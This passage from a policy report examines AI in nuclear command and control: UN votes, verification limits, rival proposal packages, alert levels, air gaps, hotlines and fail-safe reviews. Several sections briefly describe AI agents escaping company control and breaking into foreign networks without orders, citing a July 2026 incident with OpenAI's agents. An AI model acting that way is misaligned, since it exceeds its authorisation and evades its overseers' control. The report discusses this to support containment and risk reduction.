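Russia supports a UN role on access to AI but resists one that might limit Russian weapons. In November 2026 it won a vote in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, on a draft about AI and development that explicitly excludes military uses. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports a result of 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, while CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) gives 42 abstentions. CNews also reports that Western states particularly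 resisted the draft's provisions on sharing technology.

China and the United States took opposite positions at the Security Council's meeting on AI in September 2026. CNews reports that the American representative rejected global governance of AI and transferring responsibility to international organisations. China called for limits and close cooperation. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly.

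The voting record makes this contrast less sharp. China supports limits in general, but less than a year earlier it had abstained on specific texts about AI in nuclear command and autonomous weapons. The United States rejects a UN role, but its promise about its own nuclear command is more detailed than China's. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, similarly sees great-power rivalry and uneven commitments as limits on what the resolution on AI in nuclear command can achieve.

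### Can anyone check a promise about software?

None of these pledges includes verification. Under resolution 80/23, states would report on their policies voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", which lets each government decide what to leave out. Mennesson and Harjani list accountability as one of the open questions, because secrecy is normal in nuclear command.

Software is much harder to inspect than missiles. Satellites can photograph a silo, and under New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but no satellite can show whether an officer sees raw radar data or only a program's summary of it. Letting foreign inspectors examine a command network would teach them how to attack it, and engineers could change the software the day after the inspectors left.

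A state's promise may be credible even if nobody can check it, provided the state has its own reasons to keep it. Few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war without them, so rivals can probably believe the US–China statement in normal times. They would have more reason to doubt it if a leader feared being killed in a surprise attack, the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

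The broader Western formula would restrict things that militaries do want, such as faster analysis of warning data, so a government has more to gain by breaking it or interpreting it loosely. This makes it more useful than the narrower pledge but less believable. It could still have an effect inside the government that made it, because an officer or a parliamentary committee could cite it when questioning a new system, and they might have access that a foreign inspector would never get.

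Governments can't even agree on how to study verification for nuclear weapons. In the same 2025 session, Brazil and Norway proposed a group of scientific experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, which would first meet in 2027. The United States voted against it because of the cost. Russia said that it would not take part and that the group's findings would carry no weight in any negotiation involving Russia. Inspectors already have working instruments and decades of experience with the warheads and nuclear material that the group would study.

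## Which measures would reduce the combined risk?

A government can take several measures on its own, such as checking AI warnings against a separate source, and these make its forces safer whatever its rivals do. Lower alert levels, limits on military AI and a ban on hacking nuclear command systems are harder to adopt, because each means giving up something that a rival might keep. Experts have proposed all of these measures, but the evidence for them comes mostly from older agreements unrelated to AI.

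### Four packages of proposals

The most detailed plan is the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. It came out of the Normandy P5 Initiative, which also produced the 2022 paper by Waslekar and colleagues. The two organisations want the five permanent members of the Security Council to agree first and the other nuclear-armed states to join later.

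Writing for SIPRI in October 2025, Su and colleagues looked for steps that governments could take soon. They consider a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic. The Federation of American Scientists drew up its options after its February 2026 roundtable and offers them for discussion.

The newest and broadest text is the Rome Declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), which covers both nuclear disarmament and a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI. More than 200 people met near Rome from 14 to 16 July 2026, including Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists and experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026). A smaller meeting in Chicago a year earlier dealt with nuclear war (Nobel Laureate Assembly, 2025).

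| Aim | Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group | SIPRI | Federation of American Scientists | Rome Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit or test AI | A second source to check AI warnings; shared test standards | A ban on autonomous nuclear weapons | Limits on launch roles; separate tests for each use | A treaty against "reckless integration" |
| Gain time | No specific measure | No specific measure | Avoid designs that shorten deliberation | Lower alert levels; no launch on warning |
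| Protect networks | Isolate launch command; no cyberattacks on NC3 | Keep autonomous weapons from targeting nuclear sites | Barriers between support tools and decision tools | No cyber operations against NC3 |
| Explain incidents | A channel for AI malfunctions | Hotlines between pairs of states | Incident reports between companies and government | Stronger crisis communications |
| Review and practise | War games and national audits | Fail-safe reviews | Joint testing with developers | Fail-safe reviews |

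In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin welcomed the declaration but pointed out that a treaty would take years. He would start with hotlines, notices of military exercises and lower alert levels, since governments already know how to do these things.

### Keeping AI out, or testing it first

The ban that Su and colleagues propose would cover, for example, an underwater drone that carries a nuclear warhead and steers itself to a target. They know of no such nuclear system in operation, so most states would give up little by accepting a ban today. Russia is the likely exception, because it is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Su and colleagues think the ban might also have to cover vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, to stop states from evading it by relabelling a drone. This broader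 ban would also restrict conventional drones that many militaries want.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests widening the Biden–Xi statement to all nuclear-armed states. This would require little from them, but it would not limit the use of AI in warning and decision support. Officials from non-nuclear states also privately warned researchers that a promise of human control might make human decisions to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. This concern led the United States to drop the promise from its 2023 declaration on military AI.

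The participants in Rome did not define "reckless", so negotiators would first need a list of functions. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sketched one for the Federation of American Scientists. He ranks maintenance and logistics as safest, an AI adviser to a president as riskier, and AI that decides on its own or redirects missiles during an attack as most dangerous. He considers the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with that of existing warning systems, which are already partly automated, but he gives no error rates. If he is right, a treaty that banned AI from early warning could do harm.

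The Federation of American Scientists also wants barriers against function creep, in which a tool that a military bought for maintenance gradually starts to inform decisions on nuclear use. Each move to a more sensitive task would require new review, testing and permission. This would take time and money, but it would keep conventional software from gradually being used in nuclear command.

Testing has a statistical limit. If false alarms happen at random and at a steady rate, the number of error-free hours needed to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a chosen limit is about:

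hours without a false alarm = 3 / (highest acceptable rate per hour)

To show that a warning system raises fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 hours, engineers would have to run it for about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, without one. Showing fewer than one in a million hours would take about 340 years. Simulations run much faster, but they include only the crises their designers thought of.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes a numerical ceiling on the chance of an accidental launch, like those that regulators set for civil nuclear plants. A ceiling would force officials to say how much risk they accept. But nobody could tell whether a state met it, because the chance is so uncertain. In the range that Barrett and colleagues gave for mistaken launches, the high end is 350 times the low end.

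Saltini proposes a threshold that depends less on measurement, under which no failure of AI should ever have catastrophic consequences. Engineers would then have to show that something else catches each error, instead of showing that errors are rare. The Future of Life Institute suggests two ways to catch errors: a separate source of information and backup algorithms trained on different data.

Radar is probably a more reliable check on a warning from an AI model that reads satellite data than a second such model would be. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that judged from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. The programs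 were simple and hand-written, but models that learn from similar data could well share mistakes too.

### Giving leaders more time

Lower alert levels would protect against a false alarm, whether it came from AI, a faulty chip or a hacker. Crews could store warheads away from missiles or remove a part needed for launch, so that firing would take hours or days. Leaders could also end launch on warning by ruling out any launch before a nuclear explosion had confirmed an attack. The participants in Rome and Kimball want both measures.

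Governments have lowered nuclear alert levels before. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 land-based missiles off alert, and about a week later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps, without a treaty. Britain has said since 1998 that its missile submarines are normally at several days' notice to fire. Neither change led to an attack, but both came when relations were unusually good.

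In the model by Barrett and colleagues, roughly half of the risk comes from alarms outside crises, and keeping nuclear forces on lower alert could remove that half. The risk from alarms during crises would remain, and could grow, if governments restored full readiness in every crisis.

Lowering the alert level of nuclear missiles could increase the risk, because it can make a first strike more tempting. An attacker could destroy a missile in its silo while the crew was still preparing it. If a crisis began, both sides might hurry to return their missiles to high alert, and whoever finished first would have an advantage for a few hours. A rival would see the work by satellite and might take it for preparation to attack.

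Submarines at sea greatly reduce this problem. States with few survivable weapons have the strongest reasons to refuse, and may also be the most tempted to launch on a false warning. A change of doctrine avoids the race to rearm because the missiles stay ready, but that also means a rival can't see the change.

AI alone is unlikely to give leaders lasting extra time. The Future of Life Institute notes that if both sides optimise for speed, neither gains, and more decisions may pass to machines.

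Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. This would help with biological risk, because a government that kept the promise would not respond to an outbreak of disputed origin with nuclear weapons. India and Russia would have to give up the option of nuclear retaliation for biological attacks, and would lose whatever deterrence that option provides.

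### Separate networks and a ban on hacking

The Future of Life Institute proposes an air gap (no network connection) between the launch command and the systems for warning and decision support, so that an intruder or a runaway AI agent in the warning network could not send a launch order. Gryazin makes a similar argument from the July incident with OpenAI's agents. He says the incident shows why promises about a model's behaviour are not enough, although it does not show that a language model could get into nuclear command.

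An air gap doesn't stop a false report, because an officer will pass the report across it. It can also fail to keep out an intruder. The Stuxnet program damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, which had no internet connection. Someone apparently brought the program in on a portable drive.

Separating nuclear satellites and networks from conventional ones would go further, but it would also show an enemy which ones are nuclear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a conventional war the enemy has a 20% chance of attacking a shared satellite, and 5% of such attacks lead to nuclear use. The risk of nuclear use is then 1%. A purely nuclear satellite is a less useful target, so the chance of attack falls to 2%, but an attack on it looks like the start of a nuclear war and leads to nuclear use 30% of the time. Separation therefore lowers the risk to 0.6%, but it would raise the risk to 1.2%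 if the chance of attack fell only to 4%.

Separating nuclear command networks from conventional ones works best with a promise not to attack the nuclear networks. The laureates and the Future of Life Institute both want states to rule out cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The promise is also easier to make if the networks are separate, because few generals would agree not to attack a network that also directs enemy tanks.

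India and Pakistan provide some evidence that such promises can last. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them every January, through several military crises. Each side knows where the other's listed facilities are, yet neither is known to have attacked one. This evidence is limited because the agreement covers sites such as reactors, not command centres, and each government can see whether a reactor is intact.

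Spying and sabotage can look alike in a hacked network, so a ban on attacks alone would not remove most of the confusion about an intruder's purpose. A ban on all intrusions would remove it, but governments would lose intelligence about their rivals' readiness, some of which may be reassuring. Neither ban would stop an AI agent from attacking without orders, so AI companies would still need to contain their agents better.

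Su and colleagues suggest regulating behaviour in encounters at sea and elsewhere instead of banning equipment. Their model is the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which set out how warships should signal and keep their distance. The two navies met every year to discuss violations, even when relations were bad. Similar rules could keep underwater drones away from missile submarines. But the 1972 rules relied on a captain who could answer a signal, and a drone may have nobody aboard or in radio contact.

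### Explaining an incident in time

Su and colleagues propose hotlines for AI-related operations between pairs of states and single out India and Pakistan. Gryazin wants governments to test these lines regularly and to agree in advance on procedures for AI incidents. These measures would cost little. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour, often by sending each other passages of literature.

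Getting states to use a hotline is much harder than setting one up. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, and India publicly admitted the accident only two days later. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

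Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on comments by the policy researcher Chris Meserole, write that AI can also make misunderstandings between states harder to settle. States usually settle a misunderstanding by presenting evidence until both accept an explanation. If an AI system causes an accident, its owner may be unable to explain why it happened or promise that it won't happen again.

A useful message would have to stick to things that officials can establish quickly. For an AI agent that broke into a foreign network, they might report:

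- when the intrusion began and which systems the agent reached
- whether the agent is still running, and who can stop it
- which addresses or access codes it used, so that the victim can block them
- which logs the victim can examine to check this account

Officials would need to get most of this information from a company, which may be slow to find out, as OpenAI was in July 2026. The Federation of American Scientists wants regular incident reporting between developers and government, but a hotline would need a much stricter rule, perhaps requiring companies to report a suspected escape within hours. Companies would then send many false alarms, and officials would have to decide which reports to share with a rival.

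### Exercises and fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a state checks its own protection against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken nuclear use. The United States conducted one in 2022, according to Su and colleagues. Gryazin proposes that reviewers ask whether someone could corrupt an AI system's data, who is responsible for its output, and whether people can still interrupt it. He also wants states to repeat the reviews because software changes constantly. Reviews are among the easiest measures to justify because they need no agreement with a rival. But the organisation under review may control what the reviewers see and what others learn. Kimball therefore calls for independent audits and regular reports by military officials.

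The Future of Life Institute proposes war games with AI in nuclear command. None of the four packages includes an exercise with biologists, although the laureates write that humanity faces "numerous connected threats". Planners could add such an exercise fairly cheaply. In one possible scenario, sailors at a submarine base fall ill during a crisis, and the next day technicians find an intruder in the warning network. Nuclear officers, cyber specialists and epidemiologists would have to decide what to tell the president, and the organisers could see whether each group treats the others' uncertain findings as confirmation of its own.

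An exercise can reveal a problem that nobody then fixes. From January to August 2019, American officials practised responding to an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. They found shortages of medical supplies and confusion over who was in charge. COVID-19 exposed many of the same problems the following year.

Exercises can also cause alarm. During the Able Archer exercise in November 1983, NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some of its forces on higher alert. Historians disagree about how worried Soviet leaders were. Gryazin's advance notices would reduce this danger, though a suspicious rival might see them as cover for a real attack.

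### How could anyone check?

Nuclear inspectors can measure physical things. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors also have an agreed threshold, because the International Atomic Energy Agency defines how much plutonium or enriched uranium is significant. Panda, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that computing power has no such threshold, since a model's abilities also depend on its data, design and training.

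An inspector checking a promise about AI in nuclear command would first have to find out whether a system contains AI and what that AI could control. CSET's *AI Verification* concentrates on this narrower task and notes that experts have proposed few practical ways to verify most AI rules. Even this first step would require states to reveal secret networks.

Even an inspector with a complete copy of an opaque model could not predict its behaviour in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem to the Biological Weapons Convention, where private laboratories, widely available skills and equipment with peaceful uses have prevented agreement on inspections for decades. They expect military AI to be even harder.

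Partial substitutes exist, and each gives a rival some information.

| Substitute | What a rival could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published policies | Which tasks the state says it reserves for people | Whether the equipment matches the policy |
| Descriptions of procedure | Who must see raw data, and who can stop an order | Whether officers follow the procedure under pressure |
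| Exchanges on testing | Which errors engineers look for | The results, which would reveal weaknesses |
| Protected logs | What a system did in one incident | What it would do in the next |
| Monitoring of computing power | Roughly how large a model a military could train | What a small model does inside a warning system |

Fujimoto and Benz hope that computing power will be a better guide to risk in military AI than in AI generally, but they present this as a hypothesis for research. Computing power seems a poor guide to risk in early warning, because a program that misreads a satellite image can be tiny compared with a language model.

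Descriptions of procedure look more promising. India has already published an outline of its nuclear command, including which council can authorise use. A state could similarly say that an officer must see the original radar data before reporting an attack, without revealing how the radar works. There is also a precedent for exchanges on testing, since nuclear-armed states have cooperated on the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use. The idea of building confidence in this way dates back at least to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study sponsored by the US State Department.

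States could easily lie in most of these exchanges, so the exchanges can't support a treaty in which cheating brings a large advantage. They are better suited to measures that a state wants anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends self-imposed limits because a state that checks its warnings properly is less likely to start a war by mistake, even if its rival does nothing. Domestic law can help enforce such limits. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that the US Congress called for a human in the loop in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025.

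### AI that helps to monitor treaties

AI can help verify limits on nuclear weapons, though it can't easily verify limits on AI. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that governments try lower-risk uses of AI first, such as sorting satellite images and supporting verification. Su and colleagues report that the United States already uses AI to look for illicit nuclear activity around the world.

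The best evidence comes from the search for secret nuclear tests. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban collects signals from seismic stations worldwide, and software works out which ones come from the same earthquake or explosion. In 2013 Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth reported that their statistical program, NET-VISA, missed about 60% fewer events than the software then in use. It also found some events that human analysts had overlooked.

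Monitoring is a much safer use of AI than early warning because people have days or months to check the result. An analyst who doubts a suspected nuclear test can look for radioactive gas or ask for more data. Even many false alarms would mostly waste staff time.

Saltini warns, however, that incorrect or manipulated data could make a compliant state appear to be violating a treaty, or hide a real violation. Software that counts mobile missile launchers to verify a treaty could also help an attacker find them. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union handled a similar problem by confining mobile launchers to declared areas for counting while allowing them to disperse for exercises or in a crisis. A future treaty could similarly allow AI to count launchers at their bases but not to track them after they leave.
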